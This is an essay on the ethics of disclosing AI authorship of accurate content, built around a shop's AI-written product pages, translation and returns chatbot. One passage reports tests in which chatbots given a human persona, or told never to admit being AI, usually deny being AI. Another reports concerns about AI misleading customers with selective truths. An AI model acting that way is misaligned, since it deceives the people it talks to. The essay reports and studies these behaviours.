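# Disclosing AI authorship when the content is accurate

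## The question and three everyday cases

Disclosing AI authorship means telling people, in a way they will notice, that an AI wrote all or most of what they are reading, or that an AI is replying to them. Arguments for disclosure usually start from the harm done by false content, such as invented facts, faked videos and reviews by customers who do not exist. A narrower question, which more businesses probably face, is whether people are also owed disclosure when the content is true.

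A shop sells a rucksack online. An AI wrote the English product description from the manufacturer's specification sheet, which lists a capacity of 40 litres, a weight of 1.3 kilograms and a rain cover in the base pocket. An AI also translated the description for the shop's German page. When a customer asks in the chat window how long she has to return the bag, an AI answers that she has 30 days and that the shop pays the postage. All of this is true, but the shop never mentions that it used AI. Did it owe its customers that information?

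### What holding accuracy fixed removes

Assuming that the content is accurate excludes many cases from the debate. If the AI had invented a waterproof rating, the customer would object to the false rating, as she would if a careless copywriter had written it. The assumption also excludes fake reviews, because a review by a buyer who never existed is false whoever writes it, and fabricated photographs, such as one showing a hip pocket the bag lacks.

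If the content is accurate, much of the official rationale for disclosure no longer applies. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the disclosure duties in the European Union's AI Act, give the purpose of those duties as reducing the risks of "impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale, and fraud". Misinformation and fraud require a falsehood, and the rucksack page contains none. But the Commission also lists aims that still apply to accurate content, including informed decisions and personal autonomy. A customer might prefer shops that pay human copywriters, or take a good description as a sign that somebody at the shop has handled the bag. In the chat, she might want to know whether she is talking to a person.

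However, the shop may know the text is accurate while the customer does not. Suppose an employee weighed the rucksack, measured it and checked both pages against the results. The customer sees only the pages, so she can't tell a correct weight from an invented one. Suppose also, with made-up numbers, that AI writes half of all such descriptions, and that 2% of those contain an error, compared with 1% of the human-written ones. Before she learns anything about the author, her chance of facing an error is 1.5%. Once she learns that an AI wrote the text, it rises to 2%. Her reasoning is sound, but it has moved her slightly further from the truth, because this page has no errors. A note that staff had checked every figure would have helped her more.

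So even when an AI-generated text has no errors, the possibility of errors still matters because the reader is unsure whether it has any. How much it matters depends on the setting. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, argues for labelling AI-generated content on public platforms, partly because such content is often inaccurate. Fisher concedes that this argument is weaker for text in areas like customer service, where developers have strong reasons to make their systems accurate and users demand accuracy.

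### Degrees of AI authorship

"An AI wrote it" can mean different things. An employee might write the rucksack description and use software to correct the spelling of "adjustible". She might write a rough draft and have an AI rewrite it for style, or ask the AI for a draft and then change half the sentences. Or the shop's system might generate 3,000 descriptions overnight and publish them before anyone has read one. Spelling correction falls well short of AI authorship, the overnight batch clearly counts, and the heavily edited draft may or may not count.

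Fisher offers one way of drawing the line. Simple auto-complete predicts a user's next word and remains a tool in that user's hands, whereas a language model produces whole sets of propositions about a topic, which makes it a candidate for co-author. Others doubt that a single line, or even a single scale, will do. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) separates how the text came into being, how far anyone checked it, and why the writer used AI at all. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, use four measures, each of them a continuous spectrum:

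- replaceability, or how far the writer could have produced comparable text without AI;
- effortfulness, or how much work the writer put in;
- intentionality, or how firmly the writer steered the AI towards a plan of their own;
- directness, or how much of the AI's output reached the final text unaltered.

The shop's two pages rank differently on these measures. The owner could have written the English description in ten minutes, so the AI's contribution there is easy to replace. If nobody at the shop knows German, nobody there could replace its contribution to the German page. Yet the translation is also the case where the AI added least of its own, since it supplied every German word but none of the claims. How much the AI adds has carried weight in scholarly publishing. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) groups translation with language editing and prose drafting as uses that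 generally need no additional disclosure. It reserves the stricter demands for data analysis and code, where AI can affect whether other researchers can reproduce a result.

Human review is separate from how much the AI wrote, because a competent person can check a wholly AI-written text line by line. Under the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance, and a check of spelling or grammar does not count. An employee who compares the stated 40 litres with the actual bag meets that standard. For the German page, the shop needs someone who reads German and knows rucksacks. Nobody can review the chat reply before the customer sees it, but the shop can check the returns policy it gives the AI and read a sample of conversations afterwards.

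### Labels, markings and conversations

A label is a visible notice of AI authorship attached to the content. A machine-readable marking is a signal, such as a watermark or a line of metadata, that software can detect but a reader cannot see. People often use "labelling AI content" to mean either one. The AI Act requires the company that supplies the AI system to add the marking, and the firm that uses the system to add a visible label to the kinds of content that require one. According to the Commission's page, a firm publishing a deepfake (an AI-made image, recording or video that would pass as authentic) cannot rely on the marking to inform its audience, because people must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools. The same reasoning applies to the rucksack, since a watermark in the German text doesn't inform the customer unless her browser checks for it and shows her the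 result.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish visible labels that explain how content was made from those that address the harm it might do. When the content is accurate, a harm label has little to warn about, so any label on the rucksack page would have to explain how the text was made. Short labels do this badly. According to Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, readers who see a generic "AI-generated" label tend to assume that the AI authored everything, which would be wrong about the edited draft and misleading about the translation.

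The chat window differs from both pages in a more basic way. The description is a published text that is the same for every reader and cannot answer questions, whereas the chat is a direct interaction in which the AI itself replies to the person. The Commission's criteria help to define a direct interaction. The system has to be designed for a genuine two-way exchange, which excludes an automatic "we have received your message", and the AI has to communicate with the person without a human in between. If an AI drafts the answer about returns and an employee reads and sends it, the customer has dealt with an employee who used a tool. If the AI answers by itself, she may thank it or explain why the bag was a poor present for her brother, assuming that someone is reading. If she mistakes the AI for a person, an accurate answer about postage does not correct that mistake.

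### Lying, misleading and withholding

Suppose the shop's owner knows that an AI wrote the description but prints "written by our own staff" beneath it. That is a lie on the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives as making a statement to another person, believing it to be false and intending them to believe it. The accuracy stipulation excludes this case because it covers the shop's statements about itself as well as those about the bag.

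Misleading by implication is harder to exclude, because it can be done with true sentences. Above the AI-written description, the owner truthfully prints, "Our staff have walked 2,000 miles with our rucksacks," hoping readers will assume the description is based on that experience. Many will. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, and she answers that her ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him the night before.

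Withholding means leaving a fact unsaid, as the shop does in all three of the original cases. The description carries no byline and makes no claim about its author. On the traditional definition this cannot be a lie, since a lie requires a statement, but philosophers dispute whether it can be deception. James Edwin Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, distinguishes being ignorant from being mistaken: a person who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from one who believes it is Riga. On this view, keeping someone ignorant is not deceiving them. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan define deception more broadly, to include allowing a person to continue in a false belief. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, includes deliberate withholding when it misleads the uninformed person into a false conclusion.

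These definitions agree more than they seem to. If the customer has never thought about who writes product descriptions, the shop's silence merely leaves her ignorant, which counts as deception only under the widest definitions. If she assumes that a person wrote the page or is answering her in the chat, the silence leaves a false belief in place, and the philosophers disagree about whether that is deception. So whether the shop deceived her depends partly on what she already believed.

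### Process facts

The rucksack's weight is a fact about the rucksack, while the wages at the factory that sewed it are a process fact, meaning a fact about how a thing was made that makes no difference to the thing itself. The idea comes from trade and consumer law, where Kysar (2004), in *Preferences for Processes*, uses "process information" for things such as labour conditions, environmental effects and genetic modification, so far as they leave no trace in the product. AI authorship of an accurate description is also a process fact, because the text would be the same if a person had written the same words.

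People may have a claim to know a process fact. Kysar's article argues at length against dismissing such claims, and calls the distinction between process and product "far too thin and formalistic". Shoppers once looked for the union label on clothes that would have fitted just as well without it. Consumer law asks whether a fact is material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer chooses or does, and a process fact can be. AI authorship is a process fact, but that doesn't settle whether the shop should mention it.

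The term fits the chat less well. The answer about returns would read the same from a person or an AI, but the customer is still in the conversation, and what happens next may depend on which one is answering. For example, a person might bend the 30-day rule for a late parcel, which an AI may have no authority to do.

### Three positions

Some hold that a publisher owes its audience disclosure of AI authorship even when the content is accurate, because people have interests in knowing whom or what they are dealing with that go beyond avoiding error. Fisher's argument is the nearest philosophical model, though it concerns public platforms, not shops. Others hold that an audience with accurate content already has what it is entitled to, and that how the publisher produced it is the publisher's business. *Automated Propaganda* makes a related argument against legally required labels, even on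 political content, but this does not rule out a moral duty to disclose. A third position is that whether disclosure is owed depends on what the audience relies on. Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, give the example of a spell-checker, which people don't mind others using without disclosure except in a setting such as a spelling bee.

These positions disagree partly about values, which evidence will not settle, but much of the disagreement depends on facts about ordinary readers and customers. One is what people assume when a page or chat window doesn't indicate whether the words come from a person or an AI. The shop's silence misleads few shoppers if most already expect an AI, but the charge of deception by omission has some basis if most expect a person.

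Another question is whether knowing changes what people do. Sales figures from shops that disclose nothing cannot answer this because, as Kysar argues about process information in general, consumers' preferences depend partly on what others have chosen to tell them. Answering it requires comparing customers who know with customers who do not.

The last is whether a label helps people judge the content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. If shoppers respond in the same way, a label on the rucksack page would correctly tell them that AI wrote it, but would also make them more doubtful of the correct weight and volume.

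## The case that audiences are owed disclosure

Some writers treat the duty to disclose as nearly self-evident. Fairless (2026), in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, thinks organisations that address the public should adopt strong disclosure norms, and that people who use AI in their personal messages should say so. Walther's *Why AI Disclosure Matters at Every Level* gives the example of a marketing executive who drafts a client proposal with AI. Walther objects to people presenting AI-generated work as entirely their own. A shop that publishes AI-written text without a byline hasn't done that, so the case for disclosure needs a reason that also applies when nobody claims authorship.

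In *On Content Creators’ Duty to Disclose AI Generated Content*, Chan examines two arguments that people who make Instagram and TikTok videos have a duty to disclose AI-generated content. In the Argument from Regulatory Compliance, the duty follows from existing laws that require transparency and accountability, such as Europe's data-protection rules and AI Act. In the Argument from Risk Avoidance, it follows from the risks of not disclosing, some to particular people, such as viewers and other creators, and some to society as undisclosed AI content accumulates.

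Under the regulatory argument, the shop owes its customers only the disclosure that the law requires. If the law requires the shop to announce its chatbot but does not cover product pages, the shop has no duty to disclose anything on those pages. The argument also cannot help a legislator who is still deciding what to require. A defender could rightly answer that a fair law binds firms whatever they think of its reasons, and that customers may rely on firms to obey it. This explains why a shop should follow a disclosure rule but does not explain why the rule should exist.

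The risk argument is stronger. When the content is accurate, the remaining risks are that customers don't know whether to believe the page, and that thousands of shops using AI without saying so may together weaken trust.

### Fisher's cumulative case

The philosopher Sarah Fisher defends two hypotheses about synthetic content, her term for text, images, audio and video that generative AI produces. The epistemic hypothesis is that people must be able to identify such content to do as well as they can at believing truths and disbelieving falsehoods. The expressive hypothesis is that they must be able to identify it in order to value content properly as somebody's expression.

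She gives three grounds for the epistemic hypothesis. First, synthetic content may be wrong more often, especially images and audio. Second, it may also be more convincing when it is wrong, since language models write as fluently as people and, on early evidence, already persuade better than most of them. Readers could protect themselves by doubting everything, but they would then reject true content too, whereas labels would let them focus their doubts on the riskier material. Third, language models make different kinds of errors from people. A person who says something false is mistaken, lying or indifferent to the truth, and listeners are practised at judging which from the speaker's expertise and motives. A model that invents a plausible journal article has no motive to detect, so readers have to check in other ways, such as looking the article up.

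The first two grounds do not apply if the content contains no errors. If a rucksack does weigh 1.3 kilograms, an unusually convincing statement of its weight leads the customer to believe something true.

The point about distinctive errors holds up better, because the customer doesn't know that the page is free of them. On the English page, though, disclosure would still give her little to act on. She would check the figures against the manufacturer's sheet whoever had written them, and she would have the same reason to be wary of the shop's wish to sell the bag. On the German page, a note that software had translated the text from English would be more useful, because she could check a doubtful phrase about the rain cover against the original. In the chat, she would know to ask for the written returns policy.

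Fisher anticipates the objection that few laypeople know which checks to use on an AI. She is cautiously optimistic that they will learn, much as people learned to read one another without a theory of the mind. This was a reasonable hope in 2024, but the errors keep changing as the models improve. She also accepts that the case for labelling needs regular review as the technology becomes more reliable.

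The expressive hypothesis doesn't depend on errors, so it might be a better argument for labeling accurate content. Part of it concerns art. Readers would think differently of *Emma* if they learned that a machine had written it, because they admire Jane Austen's imagination as well as the words. But Fisher grants that this gives no reason to label content with more prosaic functions, such as selling products.

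Another part concerns free expression. If bots were behind a campaign to protect Brutalist architecture, the public could discount it, since bots have no say in the matter. But a capacity of 40 litres is a fact rather than an opinion, and readers don't give it weight out of respect for whoever typed it. Fisher also sees no argument for labelling AI text that people adopt as their own, such as ChatGPT's words pasted into a post, because it becomes part of their own expression. The shop's owner does much the same by publishing the descriptions under the shop's name, although it's harder to say the owner adopted 3,000 descriptions that went out overnight unread.

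The argument she calls speculative is the one that applies most closely to the shop. People can make assertions and promises only because there is a general practice of doing so sincerely. Language models produce sentences in the form of assertions without taking part in that practice, and if nobody can tell their sentences from human ones, listeners may stop expecting sincerity from anyone. The chatbot has no stake in keeping the promise "We pay the postage", but the shop does. If the shop honours whatever its chatbot tells customers, the promise is as good as one from an employee. If it would disown the reply as a machine's mistake, the customer needed to know that a chatbot wrote it before posting the bag.

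Fisher thinks these arguments together justify a duty to label, and she doesn't rely on any one of them alone. She wants social media platforms to enforce this duty on their users, because so much public debate now takes place there and platforms already curate what people see. She admits that labeling takes money and interrupts readers, and that if many AI posts go unlabeled, readers may wrongly trust whatever has no label.

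The cumulative argument is weaker for a rucksack page because most of its parts don't apply. The shop isn't hosting a debate, and its text is neither art nor opinion. The customer still has an interest in knowing which checks to make, and there is still a modest interest in keeping promises meaningful.

Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024), in *Moderating Synthetic Content*, give a more general reason for disclosure, along with the strongest challenge to the idea that provenance matters. If one user jokes that geologists recommend eating a small rock every day and another copies the identical sentence from a chatbot, the two posts have the same effects on readers who don't know the difference. The three therefore argue that platforms should remove content for the harm it does, whatever technology produced it. They treat labels differently because a label adds information and silences nobody. Readers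 want to know whether an essay that disputes climate change came from an oil lobbyist, a climatologist or a chatbot, because the source bears on how far to believe it. On a shop's own page, however, the customer already knows the most important fact about the source, which is that it wants to sell her the product. The same paper adds that an AI label on text may give readers as much reason to believe it as to doubt it, which would make it a poor warning.

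Readers can also use authorship to judge whether an idea deserves their attention. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy because an expert's decision to write one is itself evidence that the idea does. This reason applies even to accurate content, since a true idea can still waste a reader's time. But it applies only where writers choose what to write about. A shop describes everything it sells, so its description of a rucksack isn't evidence that the rucksack is worth a look.

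### A right to know one is facing a machine

Perhaps people have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, even if ignorance does them no harm. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) made an early version of this argument in *Turing's Red Flag*. A British law of 1865 required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh thinks the law was too restrictive, but he defends its principle that the public has a right to be warned of a new technology's dangers until society has adjusted to it. He therefore proposed a "Turing Red Flag law", under which designers should make autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and a system "should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent".

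One of Walsh's examples shows that the case for disclosure doesn't depend on false statements. Most online poker sites ban bots, and he suspects that most players would want to know if an opponent was one. The bot's cards are real and it follows the rules of poker, but it never tires and calculates odds precisely, so it changes the game the others agreed to play.

The law would plainly cover the shop's chat, but Walsh calls published text a grey area. The Associated Press was already producing most of its American earnings reports by computer, and a narrow reading of the law would exempt them because the software neither acts autonomously nor interacts with readers. Walsh would still like to know when a computer wrote a text, because it would affect his emotional engagement with it. He suggests that readers might accept computer-written tables of share prices without a label but want to know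 about match reports. A list of a rucksack's capacity, weight and pockets is much more like a table of share prices than a match report. Emotional engagement also gives little reason to label the German page, where a customer is checking whether her laptop will fit.

The problem is that this right may expire. Parliament dropped the red flag requirement after three decades, and Walsh accepts that society might drop his law too once AI systems are normal. AI systems are already normal, at least in chat windows.

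In *Disclosure By Design*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) give a reason to keep the warning anyway. People used to meet AI on sites built for it, but firms now connect it to phone lines and messaging services where customers may still expect a person. A customer who knows that chatbots are common still can't tell from the prose or voice whether she has reached one. Even if the replies are accurate, she may share sensitive information that she would have kept from a machine because she wrongly thinks she has reached a person, or she may grow suspicious of every reply, including those from human staff, because she can never be sure.

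Gausen and colleagues propose that an AI should always identify itself when a user asks. Accuracy already requires this, since a chatbot that answers "No, I'm Jane" has made a false statement. They tested six models by asking each one the question in 20 wordings under 35 sets of background instructions, repeating each combination ten times. When the instructions described only a helpful assistant, most of the models nearly always said they were AI. Giving the model a name, a sex and an age brought the rate below half for most of them, and an instruction never to admit to being AI brought it below 1.5% for all of them. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer chatbots may do better, but a business that gives its chatbot a human name should still check how it answers the question before customers use it.

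Disclosure on request doesn't help customers who never think to ask, as Gausen and colleagues concede. They prefer it because constant reminders would spoil role-play and other immersive uses, which some people seek out. Customers at a returns desk aren't looking for immersion, so this reason doesn't apply to the shop, and Walsh's notice at the start takes one line of text.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made an alarming version of the argument in *The Atlantic* in 2023. In the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he warned that anyone can now make "counterfeit people" who pass for real online, and that the law must forbid both making them and passing them along. He wanted watermarks like the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes, with "horrific penalties" for removing them. He thought the damage to trust would be enormous even if people learned to expose the counterfeits.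 He also warned that those who controlled the counterfeits could persuade citizens to accept their own subjugation, or that citizens might stop paying attention altogether.

The comparison with money explains why accuracy would not satisfy him. A baker who accepts a forged note may spend it without ever losing money, but each forgery in circulation makes people a little warier of notes in general. Similarly, a chatbot that passes for a person reduces trust a little, even if the information it gives is accurate.

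This argument doesn't apply to the product pages, which don't impersonate anyone. It applies to the chat only if the chatbot passes for a person, and one headed "automated returns help" doesn't. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist, which is fair when the essay is applied to shops. A chatbot's reply about postage won't lead to the subjugation Dennett warns of, though it may make customers slightly more doubtful of the next chat window.

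Readers at Daily Nous also used Dennett's own philosophy against him. He had long held that a system has beliefs to the degree that treating it as a believer is a useful way to predict it, which he called taking the intentional stance. One reader asked what principled ground he had for calling a chatbot counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as real. Others answered that he had always separated having beliefs from being a person, so he could grant that a sophisticated AI has beliefs and still forbid it to pose as human. This answer seems right, and it also applies to the shop's customer, who can want to know that the chatbot isn't an employee without settling whether it understands her question.

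### Preferring human work

Customers may also care how something was made, apart from any right to a warning. The 2023 Marvel television series *Secret Invasion* opened with AI-generated pictures of alien faces and green cityscapes. The pictures made no factual claims, and few viewers thought much about them until the director mentioned the AI, which caused an outcry. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, starts from that episode and argues that producers of art and entertainment should disclose AI authorship. Some consumers object to AI replacing human workers, some find authenticity only in human creation, and some are attached to particular artists. The article doesn't assume that the law must honour every such preference. It adds that art lets people see themselves in one another, which requires a human on both sides.

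Ghostwriters are the obvious counterexample, because the law has never required publishers to disclose them, but the article argues that undisclosed AI authorship raises problems that a human ghostwriter does not. Its account of art suggests why, since a ghostwritten memoir still puts its reader in touch with another person.

That reply doesn't help with a rucksack description, because its reader wants to learn about the rucksack. Only the objection about jobs extends to shops, where it covers the copywriter, the translator and the person who used to answer the chat. It holds even when the content is accurate, because a customer who dislikes the replacement of translators dislikes it most when the machine translates well. But customers may also care who packed the parcel or cleaned the warehouse, and a shop can't disclose everything they might care about. To single out AI, a defender of disclosure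 has to show that many customers object to it replacing workers and would act on that objection.

### Tarsney's stricter standard

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception than human speech does. Deception is usually understood to require an intention to deceive, and people disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. Ordinary norms also tolerate mild deception, such as a car maker advertising its safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. People accept this because they expect it of one another and are roughly equal in cunning. AI upsets that balance because it can tailor messages to millions of people at once and may learn to mislead them very effectively without saying anything false.

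Tarsney therefore defines deception by its effect on the audience. A statement is deceptive with respect to a question Q if it tends to push the addressee's view of Q "further away from the beliefs that she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions". Conditions are semi-ideal when she has been presented with all the available information relevant to Q and has had enough time to deliberate, given how hard Q is. They are only semi-ideal because Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well. A statement is manipulative if it tends to push her towards a choice that she would think worse under those conditions.

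Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that before reading the page the customer thinks it 40% likely that the rucksack weighs less than 1.5 kilograms. With the manufacturer's sheet and some time, she would say 98%. The description raises her estimate to 90%, which is closer to 98%, so it isn't deceptive about the weight. If the shop then adds an "AI-generated" label, her estimate drops to 75%, the same direction of change that Altay and Gilardi found for true headlines. The label moves her away from 98%, so it is deceptive on Tarsney's definition even though it is accurate.

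The result changes if the question is who wrote the page. Tarsney uses "available" to mean available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. The shop has told nobody that it used AI, so the customer wouldn't learn this even under semi-ideal conditions. She would learn only general facts. If one of these were that AI writes half of all such descriptions, she would put the chance of a human author at 50%, and the page would be deceptive about its authorship if its chatty tone moved her from 60% to 70%. But if the public record suggested that people write nine descriptions in ten, the same shift would bring her closer to the belief she would endorse. The page would then not count as deceptive, even though it made her more confident of something false. The better shops in general hide their use of AI, the more easily each of them avoids counting as deceptive.

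Tarsney's proposal survives this problem because it doesn't rely on the definition alone to produce disclosure. He also wants rules requiring publishers to reveal that AI produced the content, which model they used, what prompt they gave it and what its unedited output was, perhaps through a code that readers could scan.

One might object that a standard based on effects should treat human and AI speakers alike, since selective truths can mislead customers whether a copywriter or a model selected them. Tarsney can answer that customers have some feel for how human advertisers behave and much less for what AI can do. He also cites earlier work suggesting that AI systems could meet higher standards than people, with less difficulty, and that their right to mislead matters less. How well this answer fits depends on the case. An overnight batch of 3,000 descriptions has the scale he worries about,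 but every customer sees the same page. The German page only repeats the shop's claims. The chat adapts to each customer, and if the shop has told it to talk people out of returning things, it could do so using only true sentences.

That makes the prompt more informative than the fact of AI authorship alone. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with chatbots instructed to persuade people of a political position. Some participants saw the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a notice that they were talking to a chatbot. Others saw the chatbot's actual instructions and a banner warning that it was there to change their opinion. The finding is in the subtitle, "Disclosing Persuasive Intent Reduces Persuasion". Political persuasion is very different from a returns policy, but the result supports Chan's complaint that discussions of the duty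 to disclose often overlook how people should do it. Seeing the prompt "Describe the bag from this sheet and add nothing" would reassure a customer whom the words "AI-generated" had only made doubtful, while seeing "Don't mention the cheaper model" would warn her about a page on which every sentence is true.

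## The case that accurate content needs no disclosure

The opposing view is that the shop owes its customers nothing beyond accurate content. Defenders of this view have mostly written about academic papers, video games and the sale of grain or houses, and seldom about shops' websites. Only some of their arguments apply to selling a rucksack.

### A true text with a name behind it

Kelly Webb-Davies, an AI consultant at Oxford University, wrote *AI disclosure?* (2025) mainly about writing in universities. Her answer to the title's question is "nunya", Australian slang for "none of your business". She treats signs of AI in a text as she would spelling mistakes, ignoring them and reading for the content. She holds that anyone who puts their name to a text is accountable for it, whatever process they used.

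On this view, a publisher has two duties, to tell the truth and to answer for what it publishes. A shop that posts an accurate AI-written product page and takes responsibility for it has met both. If a customer's bag arrives without the rain cover listed on the page, she can claim a refund from the shop. Knowing that an AI wrote the page wouldn't strengthen her claim or give her anyone else to complain to.

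But a good result and an answerable person don't always settle the matter. Suppose a surgeon lets a trainee perform an operation, supervises it and takes full responsibility, and the patient recovers perfectly. If the patient learns of this only afterwards, she can still reasonably complain, because she had agreed to be operated on by the surgeon. The reader of a product page has made no such agreement. She has dealt with the shop, which still answers for the page. The customer in the chat is a little closer to the patient, since she may have explained herself at length to an employee who didn't exist. Answerability is a good defence of the two pages, but it doesn't address this customer's complaint.

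Another objection, from a reader who replied beneath Webb-Davies's original post, is that it's wrong to make people read machine-generated text that the writer hasn't spent time on without telling them. This is a serious complaint about an essay, because readers may spend an hour on something that took its author five minutes. It is much weaker for the rucksack page, which takes twenty seconds to read and which shoppers read for their own benefit.

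### Spell-checkers and unnamed copywriters

Webb-Davies also points out that writers have used speech-to-text, spell-checkers and Grammarly for years, and that most people accept the result as the writer's own work if a person controls the tool. She sees AI that adjusts the wording of someone's ideas as further along the same spectrum.

Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, work through this argument for scientific papers. They are worth hearing because they had earlier wanted journals to make disclosure mandatory, and changed their minds. They take three reasons for a mandatory rule and reject each of them:

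- Disclosure stops researchers taking credit for a machine's work. But nobody thanks a word processor, however indispensable, any more than a project that collects samples by post thanks the post office.
- Disclosure helps readers evaluate the paper. To do that it would have to identify the system, the prompt and the sentences affected, and what authors will actually write is "ChatGPT was used to assist writing this manuscript".
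- Disclosure lets editors check that a paper follows the journal's policy. But no journal forbids AI help with writing, so there is nothing to check.

They add that nobody can reliably detect AI text, which makes a mandatory rule unenforceable.

The point about blanket statements also applies to the shop, since a short label would give the customer little to act on. The practical difficulties don't apply. A scientist who has accepted a hundred small suggestions can't reconstruct which words were hers, but a shop whose system wrote 3,000 descriptions overnight knows exactly which ones they are and could add a notice to all of them in minutes. The difficulty of enforcement doesn't show that the shop has no duty to disclose, since many moral duties are hard to police and the owner knows which descriptions are AI-written without a detector.

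The four also limit their argument to AI that revises existing text for grammar, style and readability. They exclude text that AI writes from scratch because it draws on earlier publications without showing whose ideas it uses. The English description falls outside that limit, since the AI had only a specification sheet. But the reason for the limit hardly applies, because turning "1.3 kg" into a sentence doesn't deprive any scholar of credit. The German page fits the tool argument better, since the AI supplied none of its claims. Webb-Davies notes that people already accept that someone whose writing is translated remains the author of the ideas.

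Shops have not traditionally named their copywriters, and customers don't assume that the owner wrote each product description. An unsigned paragraph about a rucksack doesn't suggest any particular author. Similarly, most people who hear a president's speech know that a speechwriter drafted it, so they aren't misled when the speechwriter goes unnamed. They still hold the president responsible for what the speech says.

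The best reply is that this convention covers only which person wrote the words. Customers got used to anonymous copywriters when only people could write copy, so their acceptance can't show that they agreed to machines. That's true, but it matters only if customers benefited from the copywriter being human. The most likely benefit is a hint that somebody had handled the bag, and that hint was always weak, because a copywriter with forty products to describe in a morning would have worked from the same specification sheet. The reply has some force for the two pages, though not much.

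The convention is the opposite for chat. Readers know that a copywriter isn't present, but a chat window that opens with "Hi, how can I help?" and shows three moving dots before a reply looks like the ones people use to talk to friends, and it may well suggest that a person is typing. The comparison with a spell-checker also fails when the AI answers by itself, because a spell-checker corrects a person's writing and here no employee is choosing the words. Both analogies still support not disclosing AI use when an employee reads an AI draft and sends it herself.

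### Prejudice against honest writers

Webb-Davies's main argument is that disclosure is unfair. Experiments have found that readers think less of the same text once they believe an AI helped to write it. Some of the people who gain most from AI are writers who are already judged harshly for their English, such as people writing in a second language, speakers of stigmatised dialects and neurodivergent writers. Webb-Davies herself uses AI to cope with ADHD. She calls their position "a lose/lose situation", because AI can spare them that harsh judgement but disclosing it gives readers another reason to mark them down.

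Leaving readers to guess is no fairer, because people are bad at telling AI text from human text and mostly catch writers who lack the skill to edit out the obvious signs or the money for a better model. Experienced academics tell her privately that they use AI often, but she has never seen one of them declare it, and nobody notices because they write well enough to hide it. A disclosure rule that nobody can enforce therefore puts only honest writers at a disadvantage. Hosseini and colleagues see the same danger in peer review, where reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper. A note that AI improved the English could suggest to them that the author isn't a native speaker. They propose an optional tick-box at submission that becomes visible only after publication.

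Some firms can use this argument, though most can't, since a retailer with 3,000 listings isn't using AI to overcome a language barrier. Suppose the owner of the rucksack shop grew up in Izmir, has sold bags for twenty years and writes halting English. She tells an AI what she knows about the rucksack and it writes the page. A rival who grew up in Leeds writes his own description from the same sheet. If a label loses her sales that he keeps, customers are in effect penalizing her for her English without learning anything about the bag.

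One can object that this treats customers as people who can't be trusted with a fact. Sometimes that treatment is justified. Some employers remove names and photographs from job applications because those details have no bearing on the work and are known to distort judgement. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI authorship depends on why the customer minds it. If she thinks AI text contains more errors, she may be right in general, and an owner who has checked every figure can answer her by saying so. If she minds copywriters losing their jobs, her objection isn't a prejudice, and the owner would be hiding the fact from people who have a considered reason to want it. So the argument from prejudice gives the owner in Izmir a good reason not to disclose that AI wrote a text she knows is accurate, but it doesn't show that her customers' curiosity is illegitimate.

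Webb-Davies doesn't defend people who enter a prompt and accept the output uncritically, and she grants that openness about process has a place in, for example, research methods. Her argument therefore doesn't cover an overnight batch of AI output that no one has read. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that answers alone, because there is no writer for readers to treat unfairly. It does cover a human call-centre agent who uses AI to polish her written English.

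### When nearly everything involves AI

Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, is the best-known advocate of the argument that labels will soon be pointless. Epic's online games store competes with Steam, Valve's much larger store. Unlike Epic's store, Steam makes developers disclose AI-generated content on a game's page. On 26 November 2025, according to TechSpot, Sweeney agreed with a post by Matt Workman, a cinematographer and motion-capture specialist, urging all digital marketplaces to drop the "Made with AI" label. PC Gamer's *Epic boss Tim Sweeney thinks stores like Steam should stop labelling games* reproduces Sweeney's post. He thought the label made sense for art exhibits, where authorship matters, and for marketplaces that license digital content, where buyers need to know about rights. He thought it made no sense for game stores, because "AI will be involved in nearly all future production".

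His forecast is starting to come true, at least by developers' own account. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports that 49.9% of new releases in October 2026 disclosed AI use, up from 1.7% when Valve introduced its rule in January 2024. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* counts by year and gives 20.1% for games released in 2025 and 41.0% for 2026 so far.

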